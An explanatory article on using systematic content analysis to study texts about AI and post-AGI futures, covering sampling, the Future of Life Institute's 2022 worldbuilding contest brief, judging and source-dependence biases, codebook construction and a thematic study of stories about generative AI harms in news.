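# Systematic content analysis of AI future scenarios

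## What does content analysis of AI futures involve?

Content analysis is a method for turning a body of texts into data. Researchers attach defined labels to words, passages or whole documents, count the labels, and draw conclusions about the texts and the people who wrote them. Scholars have long used it on newspapers, propaganda and television, and some now use it on texts about the world that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may bring. Many of those texts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. "Post-AGI" describes the world after AGI exists.

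*Content analysis* (Macnamara) traces the method to 1743, when the Swedish state church examined ninety unsanctioned hymns for blasphemy, mainly by counting words and phrases and noting their context. The church found no significant difference from the approved hymns. Researchers are still divided between two later definitions. In 1952 Bernard Berelson confined the method to "objective, systematic and quantitative description of the manifest content of communication". Klaus Krippendorff's textbook definition, quoted in *Content Analysis Framework* (Reiter, 2023), refers to "replicable and valid inferences" from texts to the contexts of their use. Berelson's definition limits researchers to describing what a text says, while Krippendorff's also lets them infer an author's assumptions or an institution's interests, which is usually what people want to know about AI futures. Under either definition,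 the method provides evidence about the texts and not about the future, so finding that fifty texts expect AGI to bring abundance doesn't show that it will.

### From question to interpretation

*Content Analysis*, a 1996 manual that the US General Accounting Office (GAO) wrote for its own evaluators, illustrates the procedure with a real case. In 1987 Congress asked GAO to investigate alleged censorship at *Stars and Stripes*, the newspaper of the American forces abroad. A study of AI futures follows the same steps, starting with a question that counting could help answer, such as how many accounts of a post-AGI economy specify who owns the machines.

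The next choice is the corpus, the set of texts selected for one study. A decade of *Stars and Stripes* was too much to read, so the evaluators took every issue of the European and Pacific editions from March 1987, together with wire-service stories on the military and other sensitive topics. They chose that month because the Pacific editor in chief had been in the post for six months and the congressional inquiry had not yet begun. Their percentages therefore describe only that month.

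Researchers then choose the unit of analysis, which is the piece of text they code and count. It can be a sentence, a passage or a whole text. Small units have clear boundaries but leave out the surrounding argument. Large units contain several ideas, and GAO warns that coding whole texts is almost always unreliable. The evaluators nonetheless coded whole news stories, which is easier to defend than coding a forty-page AI scenario as one unit.

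A code is a label that a reader attaches to a unit. The codebook lists each code with its definition, examples and rules for doubtful cases. Categories must cover every case without overlapping, which is why the *Stars and Stripes* codes for the image of the military included "mixed" alongside negative, neutral and positive. In a quantitative study, the list has to be final before counting starts. Macnamara explains that adding a category halfway through makes the counts unreliable, because texts coded earlier may have contained the same thing.

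Coding requires slow, careful reading, and most coders of AI futures will have opinions about AI that they bring to the texts. Several people therefore code some of the same texts separately and compare results. Intercoder reliability is the extent to which independent coders assign the same codes, usually corrected for chance agreement. Validity is the extent to which a code measures what the study says it measures. Coding can be reliable but not valid. For example, two coders who mark every mention of robots as "unemployment" will agree perfectly, but the code will not measure how often the texts discuss unemployment.

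Counting comes late in a content analysis and takes little time. In the newspaper study, 47 percent of the wire-service stories gave a negative image of the military, compared with 35 percent in the European edition and 27 percent in the Pacific edition. Censorship would produce such a gap, but ordinary editing for a military readership might too, and the count cannot distinguish between them. The evaluators gave their figures to a panel of professional journalists, who judged whether censorship had occurred.

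### One sentence, coded several ways

An account of a post-AGI economy might include the line "By 2040 the machines do the work, and every household gets its share of what they earn."

Suppose a scenario says that by a certain date machines will work and every household will receive a "share" of their earnings. Its manifest content is what it says outright, including the date, the working machines and the household income. Coders will rarely disagree about these. Its latent content is what a reader must infer, such as that somebody has the power to collect and divide the earnings, that money still matters, and that payment goes to households rather than individuals. Coders may well disagree about this content. One may interpret the "share" as coming from a tax, another from common ownership of the machines, and a third as a gift from the company that runs them.

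Deductive coding takes its codes from an existing theory or checklist. An economist might start with a list of income sources (wages, property, public payments, not stated) and find that the line could fit either property or public payments. The codebook then needs a rule, perhaps that "property" applies only where the text names an owner, in which case the line is coded as "not stated". Inductive coding draws the codes from the texts. After a few dozen accounts, a reader might notice that such payments are often called a "share", a "dividend" or an "inheritance", and create a code for income as a birthright, which was not on the economist's list.

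The two distinctions are independent, since a checklist can cover hidden assumptions and an inductive code can be based on explicit wording. Deductive codes make studies comparable but miss what the researchers did not anticipate, while inductive codes fit the corpus they came from but sometimes don't fit others. A common compromise, which Macnamara takes from the methodologist Kimberly Neuendorf, is to read a subset of the texts, build the codebook from that reading and from theory, and then keep the codebook fixed.

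Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, offer a small inductive study of how the scenario planning literature defines "scenario". They searched that literature for sentences beginning "a scenario is" or "scenarios are", found 405, and kept the 77 that were definitions. They used software to count the words, then grouped the 26 most frequent terms into six categories that they had not set in advance. "Future" came first, with 85 mentions in 53 of the definitions. In the resulting composite definition, a scenario is a plausible narrative about the future, shaped by outside forces, and one of a set of distinct alternatives. They conclude that people in the field are less confused about the word than they tend to claim. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the sample includes paraphrases and quotations of earlier definitions, so a popular wording could be counted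 several times without reflecting independent agreement.

### Five kinds of text

Studies of AI futures draw on contest entries, essays by company leaders, forecasts, policy scenario sets and fiction. The purpose of each kind of text partly determines its content.

Contest entrants write to win, and they follow a brief that sets out the rules and questions. If the brief asks for a hopeful world in which AGI already exists, the number of hopeful entries mostly reflects the brief, and the entrants' own assumptions show in what the brief left open.

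Company leaders write for the public, investors, staff and legislators, and they have a stake in how these readers feel about the technology. Their essays often promote what scholars call a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared and publicly promoted picture of a desirable future reached through science and technology. One executive's essay can propose such a picture, but a researcher has to look at other texts to learn whether anyone else shares it.

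Forecasters try to say what will happen, when, and how likely it is. They tend to leave out whatever they cannot date or estimate, so omitting a subject doesn't necessarily mean they thought it unimportant.

Governments commission scenario sets to test policies against several futures. Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) developed five scenarios in 2023 and published them in 2025. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* says of them, "They are not predictions." The successor, *AI Scenarios 2030*, appeared in 2026 with five new scenarios, ranging from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off", which GO-Science built from six critical uncertainties. One of the five describes a take-off because GO-Science designed the set to cover a range of futures, not because it gives a take-off a 20 percent chance.

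In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey of the tools people use to think about AI's future, Avin (2024) gives four reasons fiction is a poor guide: it needs to entertain, it tends to give AI a body such as a robot's, only a narrow range of authors get attention, and there is no penalty for misleading readers. Avin also values fiction for its freedom of imagination. These limits matter to content analysts because a corpus full of androids may reflect the demands of film more than what anyone expects of AI.

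### Scenario, forecast and vision

A scenario is a text that describes how the future could unfold, without necessarily saying that it will. A forecast is a claim about what will happen or how likely it is. A vision describes a future its author wants or promotes. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide by Börjeson and colleagues, sorts studies of the future by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. *The field of scenarios*, by Goeminne and Mutombo, connects these questions to predictive, explorative and normative thinking. The guide uses "scenario" for all of them, as do many practitioners, so texts can't be sorted reliably by their titles.

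The line about machines and households shows why it matters whether a text is a forecast, a scenario set or a vision. In a forecast, the line is a prediction that can be checked against events in 2040. In a scenario set, it describes one of several possibilities, so a different outcome in 2040 would not make it a mistake, and critics can fairly ask only whether it is plausible, coherent and useful. In a vision, it is a proposal, and critics can object that people would not want such a life or could not achieve it. A coder can give the line the same content codes in all three, but a researcher who pools the texts and reports that most of them "expect" universal payments is misreporting possibilities and wishes as predictions.

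A single text can also mix these kinds of claim. An executive may predict in one paragraph when AGI will arrive and call for a better health system in the next. Coders can distinguish the two by using a separate code for the kind of claim and applying it to each passage rather than to the whole text.

### Neighboring practices

Content analysis can show how common an idea is in a defined corpus and which other ideas appear with it, using a procedure that another reader can repeat. Three other practices are often called content analysis or appear alongside it in the same article.

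Critical discourse analysis examines how language supports power. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, takes a similarly critical approach to twelve narratives about AI, including the idea that AI systems "decide" things. Rehak argues that this wording draws attention away from the companies and authorities that build and deploy the systems. Counting uses of "decide" could not establish this, because it requires an argument about who benefits. However, Rehak calls the article a "spotlight analysis" rather than a systematic mapping, and it does not show how often each narrative occurs. Scholars disagree about the boundary between discourse analysis and content analysis. According to Macnamara, Neuendorf places discourse analysis outside content analysis, while others want to combine interpretation and counting.

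An expert typology sorts futures, or ways of studying them, into types based on the expert's knowledge. *Scenario types and techniques* reviews nine typologies of futures studies and finds no consensus among them. Avin's survey, another example of this approach, ranges from fiction and single-discipline books through expert surveys, trend extrapolation and workshops to role-play. It includes a table of strengths and limits, and Avin says the examples reflect personal familiarity and preference. A typology can include a future that nobody has written about yet, whereas content analysis counts only what is in its corpus. But a typology doesn't show how many texts belong to each type, or whether other people would sort them the same way. The two methods can be combined by using scenario archetypes, which are recurring types of future such as collapse or continued growth. An expert may propose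 the archetypes, and coders with written rules can then test them on a corpus.

Avin closes by asking whether certain narratives dominate people's imagination without sufficient warrant. Content analysis can address whether they dominate, within the limits of its corpus, but judging whether that dominance is warranted requires other evidence.

Part of that evidence comes from grading forecasts against events, the only one of these practices that measures accuracy. Grading requires claims with a date and a clear test. Where forecasts are stated as probabilities, it also requires many of them, because one miss does not refute a forecast of 70 percent. Avin writes that no tool reliably predicts the future of AI and that experts' predictions "tend to fare poorly", for reasons that include bias, partial perspectives and nonlinear trends. The survey bases this conclusion on earlier research and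 does not score forecasts itself. Grading does not apply to scenarios that were never meant as predictions, and a forecast for 2045 cannot be graded yet. Content analysis can describe both now, including the assumptions on which the forecast depends.

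## Which texts are compared, and how does their selection shape the result?

Researchers choose which texts to read before they code any, and that choice can determine much of the result. The population is the full set of texts that the conclusion should cover, such as every published account of life after AGI. Nobody has a list of all those texts, so researchers use a sampling frame, which is a list they can draw from, such as the entries to a contest, the results of a database search or the publications page of a ministry. The corpus can include only texts that are in the frame.

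Inclusion rules state which items on the list count, by date, language, length, authorship or subject. Researchers should write them before they start reading, since someone who already knows the texts can usually find a reason to drop an inconvenient one. The rules also have to cover irregular entries. In the public gallery of Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course*, a program of the Foresight Institute, one item is labelled as a test of the submission form. Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest*, held in late 2025, let one person submit several pieces, so a researcher would have to decide whether to count pieces or people.

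Researchers next choose whether to code every text on the list, a random sample, or only the famous ones. A random sample is less precise than the full list. If twenty texts were drawn at random from 144, a share near one half would be accurate to within about 20 percentage points either way, at 95 percent confidence. That margin doesn't apply to twenty prizewinners, because judges picked them for qualities that may be related to whatever the researcher wants to count. Fame also selects for certain qualities, since people pass on texts that are striking or have a powerful author, and seldom share a calm scenario by an unknown writer. Famous texts therefore suit a study of what the public has read, but they are a poor guide to what people who write about AI assume.

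### The worldbuilding contest of 2022

A contest seems to solve the problem of the sampling frame, since the organizer has a list of entries that people wrote in the same months to the same instructions. In January 2022, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on the large-scale risks and benefits of technology, opened a contest with up to $100,000 in prizes for descriptions of a plausible and desirable 2045 in which AGI exists. According to FLI's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams took part, with 352 members from 44 countries, and 20 of their worlds became finalists.

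Even the total number of entries is uncertain. Jackson Wagner, one of the finalists, mentioned about 150 submissions, while Jones (2022), in *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, mentioned "hundreds of applications". Entry numbers don't resolve the difference, since The Millennium Project, a futures research network, had number 468. Some of these figures may include registrations that never became complete entries. Calculating a percentage of all entries therefore requires FLI's own list.

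Entrants had to accept seven ground rules:

- The year is 2045.
- AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is advancing fast, and AI is transforming the world one sector at a time.
- The US, the EU and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are rising quickly as major players.
- The world has avoided large wars and every other kind of global disaster.
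- Life in 2045 is no dystopia, and people have good reason for hope.

They then had to submit four parts. The first was a timeline from 2022 to 2045 with at least two events and one figure, such as a change in GDP, for every year. FLI marked down timelines that covered fewer than 23 years and disqualified those with fewer than ten. The second was a pair of short stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each about one day in somebody's life in 2045. The third was answers to a set of questions, and the fourth was an original piece of art, music or video, lasting no more than five minutes. Researchers who code only words will leave out the fourth part, and they should state this in their inclusion rules.

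The announcement listed fourteen questions, with a limit of 250 words for each answer except the fourth, which could run to 500:

1. How has AGI stayed safe and under control?
2. Does one AI system far outclass the rest, or are there a few such systems, or many of similar ability?
3. How did the world avoid AI arms races and wars?
4. Who holds national decision-making power in the US, the EU and China, and how has advanced AI changed that?
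5. Is wealth more or less equally distributed across the world than in 2022, by how much, and why?
6. What major problem has AI solved?
7. What new social institution has been important?
8. What new technology other than AI has been important?
9. How have countries changed the way they govern emerging technologies?
10. How has AI transformed one sector of the entrant's choice?
11. What is the life expectancy of the richest 1 percent and the poorest 20 percent, and how has it changed?
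12. Which human rights do people in the US enjoy more fully than in 2022, and which less?
13. What is the answer to the same question for a second country?
14. What is a notable trend in how people find fulfillment?

The Millennium Project says its entry answered 13 questions. FLI revised its announcement on 21 January, three weeks after the contest opened, to explain the purpose of the ground rules. Researchers should therefore keep a dated copy of the brief and check it against the form that entrants filled in.

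### What the brief decides in advance

An entrant who expected a war between the US and China by 2045 had to write about peace or stay out of the contest. Finding peace in all 144 entries would not show how many entrants expect it. The questions have a similar effect on subject matter. Nearly every complete entry will discuss inequality because question 5 is about it, so the useful codes are the ones that record how entrants answered.

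| Theme in the entries | Where it comes from | What entrants could still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Peace between the major powers | Ground rule; question 3 | What kept the peace |
| AGI under control | Question 1 takes it for granted | The method, and who applies it |
| Three centers of power | Ground rule; question 4 | Who makes decisions inside each |
| Inequality | Questions 5 and 11 | Whether the gap grows or shrinks |
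| A new institution | Question 7 | Its purpose and powers |
| Rights in the US | Question 12 | Which rights gain and which lose |
| Talking with animals | Nothing in the brief | Whether it appears at all |

The finalists included both extremes from the last column. Wagner mentions a world in which AI lets people communicate with animals, which nobody had asked for. Inequality persists in "Hall of Mirrors", a third-place world that the Future of Life Institute later featured in a podcast. The rules allowed inequality, so its presence is better evidence of what the world's authors thought than the absence of war is.

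Entrants could also follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. In the comments on the announcement, one reader proposed a world where AGI holds all the real power but leaves many decisions to the US, the EU and China because humans still want them to matter. A coder of manifest content would record a balance between three powers, while a coder of latent content would record that none of the three is in charge.

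The brief can also affect subjects it never mentions. In another comment, the user kokotajlod compares this to asking for hopeful stories about COVID-19 in January 2020. Writers would have made the virus less infectious and less deadly, and masks more effective. Writers whose scenarios must reach a good 2045 will likewise tend to make AGI arrive slowly or be easy to control.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose entrants believe there is a 20 percent chance that AGI will be easy to control. They expect a good 2045 in 90 percent of cases if it is easy and in 30 percent if it is hard. Out of 100 possible futures, 18 would then be good with easy control and 24 would be good with hard control. Control is easy in 18 of these 42 good futures, or 43 percent. Entrants who honestly described typical good futures would therefore depict control as easy at more than twice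 the rate they expect.

In a later comment on the announcement, Wagner admitted that the story in the entry made new institutions such as prediction markets seem effortless to adopt, though in reality this was "a bit of a longshot". A coder who read only the entry would have recorded an optimism that Wagner did not hold.

The designers of the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest knew that its rules were restrictive. In *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre acknowledged a tension between the huge change that AGI would bring and a world that otherwise resembles today's. Entrants were supposed to resolve this tension. Because the rules hold politics fairly steady, a researcher can compare how different teams explain the same outcome, which is hard to do with free-form essays.

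Other organizers have set different themes. In Existential Hope's *Worldbuilding Course Worksheet*, the year is 2035, AI is still a tool under human direction, automation has disrupted knowledge work, and many people are being left behind. A reader who compared those worlds with FLI's might conclude that writers had grown less confident about AGI and more worried about jobs, when they had only followed different instructions. Iowa State University's *Worldbuilding Competition Rules Instructions* (2024) required a section on cultural, religious and intellectual impacts, so religion should appear in every complete entry. FLI reversed its own theme in *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), a contest for educational material about the risks of superintelligence, which drew more than 180 submissions. Film funding can also come with a theme. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Peter Diamandis offers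 $3.5 million to filmmakers who portray AI* that the money is for films with AI as the hero.

### What judging adds

After the deadline of 15 April 2022, the judges had a month to choose 20 finalists. FLI planned to publish those worlds online, collect public feedback for a month, and have the judges use it in ranking them. It offered 18 ranked prizes, from $20,000 to $1,000, and up to five more at the judges' discretion. A corpus of the finalists covers about 14 percent of the teams, and limiting it to prizewinners barely narrows it further.

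Suppose 36 of the 144 entries describe an international agency that inspects AI laboratories. The judges like the idea and pick ten of those 36, along with ten of the other 108. The agency then appears in a quarter of all entries but half of the finalists. Even if a researcher coded every finalist correctly, the idea would look twice as popular among entrants as it was. The remedy is to code a random sample of the losing entries and compare it with the finalists. Without access to the losing entries, a researcher can describe the finalists but cannot separate the entrants' preferences from the judges'.

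Public feedback partly reflects the size of each team's following. The Millennium Project asked its readers to comment on its entry, and Wagner recommended favorites on a discussion forum, including Wagner's own world. It isn't clear how much either appeal affected the ranking, but a first prize doesn't show that the general public preferred that entry.

### Ten texts from one source

Counting texts treats each one as separate evidence, which is misleading when their authors have read, cited or answered one another. The repeated wordings in the study of scenario definitions are an example.

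In a hypothetical set of fifteen essays about who will receive the income from machines after AGI, ten authors have read the same well-known essay, which proposes a national fund, and all ten propose one. Of the five who haven't read it, one proposes a fund and four propose something else. If each essay counts separately, 11 of 15 (73 percent) favor a fund, but if the ten count as a single source, the result is 2 of 6 (33 percent).

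A study of which ideas are in circulation should count all fifteen texts, because readers will come across the fund in eleven of them. The figure of 2 in 6 is more accurate for a study of how many people arrived at the idea separately. It may still discount the ten authors too heavily, since they could have rejected the essay. Their agreement is some evidence that the proposal is persuasive, but judging how persuasive would also require finding people who read the essay and disagreed.

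Survey statisticians estimate an effective sample size when observations are related but not identical. For a group of *n* related texts, it is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *r* measures how similar the answers within the group are, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for identical. Ten texts count as about 3.6 independent texts if *r* is 0.2, 1.8 if it is 0.5, and one if it is 1. Researchers can rarely estimate *r* well from a small corpus, so it is often more honest to report the count both by text and by source.

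Some contests on AI futures give all entrants the same source material. Entrants to Keep The Future Human's contest had to engage with the key ideas of one essay, also called *Keep The Future Human*, and the organizers advised them to set aside two or three hours to read it. Anthony Aguirre wrote the essay and judged the entries with colleagues at the Future of Life Institute. If a hundred entries called for a halt to AGI, they would show that a hundred people or teams could present Aguirre's argument. In Existential Hope's 2026 challenge, all entrants must first take the same 90-minute course, and Aguirre is one of its guest lecturers.

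The links extend beyond one person to a shared sponsor. The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* lists the 2022 contest, a screenwriting competition, the Foresight course and a set of 13 AI scenarios as parts of a single project. Treating these as four separate signs of growing hope about AI would count the same sponsor four times.

Ideas also move between kinds of text. Aguirre recalls that participants at an FLI worldbuilding event in 2019 came up with the idea of AI assistants that have a legal duty to act in their user's interest, and that this led to two published papers. In a corpus containing both the papers and the event's stories, the same idea would appear as academic opinion and as fiction.

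Language models are a newer source of similarity between scenarios. Writers who rely on the same model may share phrases and plots without having read each other. Iowa State University banned AI-generated text from entries, Existential Hope allows AI tools, and Keep The Future Human asked entrants to rate their use of AI from 0 to 10. Researchers can use such ratings to check whether heavier users wrote more similar worlds.

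Dates help to rule out some influences between texts. All teams in FLI's 2022 contest worked toward the same deadline, and FLI published the finalists only afterward, so no team could have copied a published finalist. Teams could still talk on the contest's Discord server, and many may have read the same books.

### Language, region and community

The 352 people came from 44 countries, but as many as 309 of them could have come from a single country, so the figure doesn't establish a broad view of the world. A researcher needs the number of entrants, and preferably of finalists, from each country. Wagner mentions a Kenyan team whose world has "digital nations" instead of today's political divisions, but one team can show only that an idea exists in a region, not that it is common there.

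Language requirements limit which texts are compared. Keep The Future Human accepted entrants from anywhere but required an English version of each entry. Translation may remove terms that would have interested an inductive coder, and people who cannot write or pay for good English may not enter. Searching for "AGI" in English also leaves out texts in other languages. Researchers can search in other languages using local terms and have native speakers code the results, or limit their conclusions to texts in English.

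FLI also required every entrant to discuss power in the US, the EU and China, and rights in the US. Only question 13 let entrants choose a country. Counts of how often entries mention each country would therefore mostly reflect what FLI asked about, but the answers to question 13 could show which places entrants thought of for themselves.

The community entrants come from may matter as much as their nationality. FLI wanted to find people outside its network, but it also advertised the contest on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already worry about AI risk. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) records that a joint team from two research centers, one of them devoted to existential risk, won a second prize. Wagner describes one finalist, which may be the same team's entry, as the work of seven people with backgrounds in AI governance and existential risk. Because the finalists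 included specialists, they shouldn't be treated as a sample of the public, though these examples don't show how common such entrants were.

The brief kept some members of the same community away. Several commenters expected AGI to lead to superintelligence within a few years at most, so they thought no plausible story could satisfy the rules. One of the designers replied that the aim was to vary one thing at a time and that fast change after AGI was not guaranteed. People who agreed with the critics had a reason not to enter, so their absence does not show that few people hold their view. Others hesitated over the compulsory artwork. FLI encouraged teams, partly by doubling the prize for a team of five, and the average team had 2.4 members. A shared entry may be a compromise that no single member would have written.

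### Comparing contest entries with company essays

Suppose that 80 percent of contest entries describe an institution that oversees AI, but only 30 percent of essays by company leaders do. Company leaders may care less about oversight, or the gap may arise because FLI asked every entrant how AGI had stayed under control and what new institution had been important, while nobody asked the company leaders those questions. Each group of writers produced a different kind of text, so the comparison cannot show whether the writers or the kind of text caused the gap. Statisticians call this confounding, and coding more texts of the same two kinds would not remove it.

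A third group of texts, essays written without a brief by people like the contestants, would help separate the effect of the kind of text from the effect of who wrote it. If 40 percent of those essays described such an institution, the kind of text would account for 40 of the 50 percentage points and the authors for the other 10. This assumes that a brief would change what executives write as much as it changed what contestants wrote. Having executives answer FLI's questions would test that assumption, though few are likely to volunteer.

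Texts of different kinds by the same author are easier to find. In a comment on Wagner's post, the entrant behind World 281 mentioned an appendix that examines the entry's proposals more critically. The entry and the appendix share an author and an imagined world but differ in purpose, so any difference in tone cannot come from who the author is. Members of the research team that won second prize may also have academic papers that a coder could compare with their entry. A researcher can use these comparisons to estimate how much the format affects a text, then check whether the gap between contestants and executives is larger than that effect.

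Without such pairs, a researcher has to match the texts as closely as possible. Both groups of texts should address the same question under the same premise. FLI's entrants described a world where AGI had already gone well, so the fair comparison is with passages where an executive also assumes success, excluding warnings about what could go wrong. Length matters too, because longer texts have room for more subjects. An FLI entry could contain at most 5,750 words of stories and answers, plus the timeline, while a company leader can write at any length.

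The texts should also date from about the same time. The contestants finished in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, whereas an executive writing in 2024 or later had seen far more capable systems. The selection process should be similar too, but judges chose the prizewinning entries, while the famous essays became famous because of their readers. A later section covers how researchers have chosen executives' essays, and whether leaving out a subject means anything when nobody asked the author about it.

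## How are scenarios coded and their assumptions counted?

To compare contest entries with company essays, researchers need codes that two people can apply to both in the same way. Many hopeful accounts of AI seem to assume that "the gains from AI are widely shared", but two coders could interpret this differently. "Gains" might mean income, cheaper goods or longer lives. "Widely" might mean that nearly everyone ends up better off, or that the gap between rich and poor shrinks. "Shared" might refer to one country or the whole world.

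These choices can reverse a result. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes the blog No Set Gauge, which describes a best case resembling a "more unequal" and much richer Norway, with AI in place of oil and a great standard of living for everyone. The passage supports the assumption if "widely shared" means that everyone benefits, but contradicts it if the phrase means greater equality. Either definition is defensible, but the researcher has to pick one before coding. The version below covers how many people benefit, and inequality is coded separately.

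The definition also shouldn't depend on how the gains reach people. Trammell and Ho's *Controlling the capital after AGI* compares proposals for redistributing income after AGI, including a universal basic income, and warns that AGI could greatly increase the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and so increase inequality. Describing enormous growth is therefore not the same as assuming that most people benefit from it.

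### Writing the codebook entry

To the definition and example in a codebook entry, Suh (2021), in *Analyzing qualitative data*, adds criteria for inclusion and exclusion. The template in *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026) reserves the exclusion criteria for near misses, meaning content that coders could easily mistake for the real thing. Nobody will confuse shared gains with robot soldiers, but people do confuse them with economic growth. An entry for the assumption might look like this:

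| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Label | Gains widely shared |
| Definition | In the future described, AI makes most people in that society materially better off |
| Stated | A passage asserts this outright |
| Implied | No passage asserts it, but the coder can quote a detail that would make little sense if most people had missed out |
| Contradicted | A passage shows a minority taking most of the gains while most people gain little or lose |
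| Absent | No passage settles who gains |
| Include | Any route, such as wages, public payments, ownership or free services |
| Exclude | Growth alone; falling inequality alone; hopes, promises and recommendations |
| Example of "stated" | Machines do the work, and every household gets a share of what they earn |

"Implied" is the hardest value to apply. A story about one comfortable person in 2045 doesn't show that most people are comfortable, but if it mentions that the city's last food bank closed because nobody came, the coder has a detail to quote. The entry also needs a rule for texts in which conditions change over time. For example, coders could code the conditions at the latest date described, so that a decade of mass unemployment followed by general prosperity counts as "stated".

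*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) is a borderline case. It sets out OpenAI's goals, one of which is to accelerate the economy "while working to ensure the gains are widely shared". One coder might choose "stated" because the passage nearly repeats the code's label. Another might choose "absent" because the passage describes what a company is trying to do, not how things turn out. The rest of the essay supports both readings. Altman and Pachocki write that electricity reached rural America unevenly and then transformed ordinary life, and that this is happening again with AI. But they also write that a future with broad benefits won't come automatically and that such technologies can concentrate power.

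Coders can settle the case by not counting hopes, aims and promises, and by giving an explicit statement that the outcome is open more weight than an analogy. To test a passage, they can ask whether its author could have written it while believing that most of the gains might go to a few people. Altman and Pachocki could have, so coders should record the value as "absent". The same rule applies to OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which expresses a wish for AGI's benefits to be "widely and fairly shared". It also applies to Sam Altman's *Three Observations*, which describes broad distribution as critical but says greater equality does not seem "technologically determined".

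"Absent" is still an odd label for essays that discuss distribution at some length. This code alone would group them with an essay about protein folding that never mentions money. Coders can avoid this by recording the topic separately from the position taken on it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) does this by listing both the number of papers that discussed a subject and the stances those papers took. Two extra yes-or-no codes would be enough here, one for whether the author discusses who gains and one for whether the author presents sharing as an aim. *Built for broad benefit* would get "yes" on both and "absent" on the assumption.

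A scenario's code can also depend on whether coders use its charts. One of the 2026 scenarios from GO-Science combines substantial growth with widespread job displacement, and the chart beside it rates the scenario weak on "Distribution". Coders who use the chart can reasonably choose "contradicted", while coders who read only the prose have to guess how the gains from growth were distributed.

Researchers find such problems by trying the entry out. Lab Wiki's *Codebook & Team Coding* recommends starting with a few texts that differ as much as possible, and having two coders work in parallel and then reconcile their versions. A contest story, an executive's essay and a government scenario would be a sensible start. This takes time. For *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers, one researcher first coded 20 of them. The team of three then met weekly for 11 weeks to discuss doubtful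 cases and revise the definitions, after which the first researcher applied the codebook to all 102.

### Building themes from passages

The shared-gains code is deductive, whereas thematic coding is usually inductive. Coders first attach short labels to whatever seems relevant in a passage (open coding), then work out how the labels relate and group them into themes (axial coding). *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* defines a theme as a pattern of shared meaning across codes, not just a topic label. The work is usually gradual. For *AI Watermarking* (2026), two researchers needed six rounds with 31 of their 49 documents to reach 56 codes in 13 themes.

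The best example for AI futures is *Anticipating Impacts*, in which Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) studied what harm people expected from generative AI in the news. Between 3 August and 10 September 2023, they collected 156 short stories from residents of European Union countries through Prolific, an online survey panel. A third of the writers took part as news consumers, a third as content creators, such as journalists and copywriters, and the rest as "technology developers", which in practice meant anyone who worked in information technology.

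Each person wrote a story of about 300 words, set five years in the future, about how generative AI could create "risks or negative impacts" for the news environment. They earned £11, plus a £2 bonus if their story was in the best tenth. They could write in their own language, and the researchers machine-translated the stories.

Kieslich and colleagues removed 20 stories that were off the subject, 12 of them by news consumers. They then looked for stories that a chatbot might have written, using four warning signs:

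- a detection tool put the likelihood of AI authorship at 50 percent or more
- the writer finished in under 20 minutes
- the writer spent less than two minutes on the instructions
- the story resembled those that ChatGPT produced from the same task

They dropped the 17 stories with at least two of these signs. That left 119: 35 by news consumers, 41 by content creators and 43 by technology developers.

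Two of the researchers independently coded the same 30 stories, ten from each group, and merged their lists of codes. The lead researcher coded the other 89 and added codes as new ideas appeared, keeping the supporting quotations in one document. All three then read the quotations and agreed on a final scheme over three long meetings.

The labor theme shows how the researchers sorted passages into codes and codes into themes. In one story, a man called Marcos finds that he can't compete with AI and that nobody calls him with work anymore. In another, news organizations fire journalists who are slow to learn the new tools. The researchers coded passages like these as "competition" and "job loss", and grouped those codes with three others under labor. They used "job loss" for individuals and "unemployment" for losses across an organization or the whole labor market.

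They ended up with 50 specific impacts in ten themes:

| Theme | Specific impacts | Examples | How common, as the researchers describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media quality | 16 | Errors, sensationalism | In nearly every story |
| Labor | 5 | Job loss, competition | Frequent in all groups |
| Trustworthiness | 5 | Mistrust, trouble telling fact from fiction | In most stories |
| Social cohesion | 5 | Polarization, discrimination | Frequent in all groups |
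| Political | 4 | Misinformation, manipulation | Among the most mentioned |
| Well-being | 4 | Addiction, mental harm | Mostly among news consumers |
| Legal rights | 4 | Copyright, lawsuits | In a few stories, from all groups |
| Autonomy | 3 | Loss of control or orientation | Rare, and never among content creators |
| Security | 2 | Hacking | Rare |
| Education | 2 | Poor media literacy | Infrequent, but in all groups |

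The number of specific impacts is not a measure of popularity. Media quality has 16 partly because the researchers divided it finely.

The last column uses words instead of numbers because Kieslich and colleagues did not publish the number of stories in each theme. This makes some of their comparisons hard to check. For example, they write that technology developers were the ones who raised security, but their table also lists a security code for news consumers and illustrates the theme with a news consumer's story.

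The differences between groups may also have arisen because participants were instructed to make their main character a member of their own group. The researchers attribute the prominence of well-being in news consumers' scenarios to that group's role in the news environment, but developers asked to write about an ordinary reader might have worried about the reader's well-being too. Everyone also read a briefing that named accuracy, attribution and bias as limitations of generative AI, and all three were among the 50 impacts.

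The study is stronger evidence of the range of ideas. Its writers thought of moral dilemmas and economic pressures that the researchers had not found in earlier expert assessments, and one or two stories are enough to show that an idea exists. The list of 50 is also useful to other researchers. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) used a language model to write stories from prompts that contained specific impacts and their themes. Counting the themes in those stories would reveal little, since the prompts had determined which themes appeared.

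*My Future with My Chatbot* (2024) used a similar writing task and also asked people why the impacts in their stories mattered to them. Their answers give coders a direct account of the writers' values, so coders don't have to infer everything from the plot.

### Presence and rate

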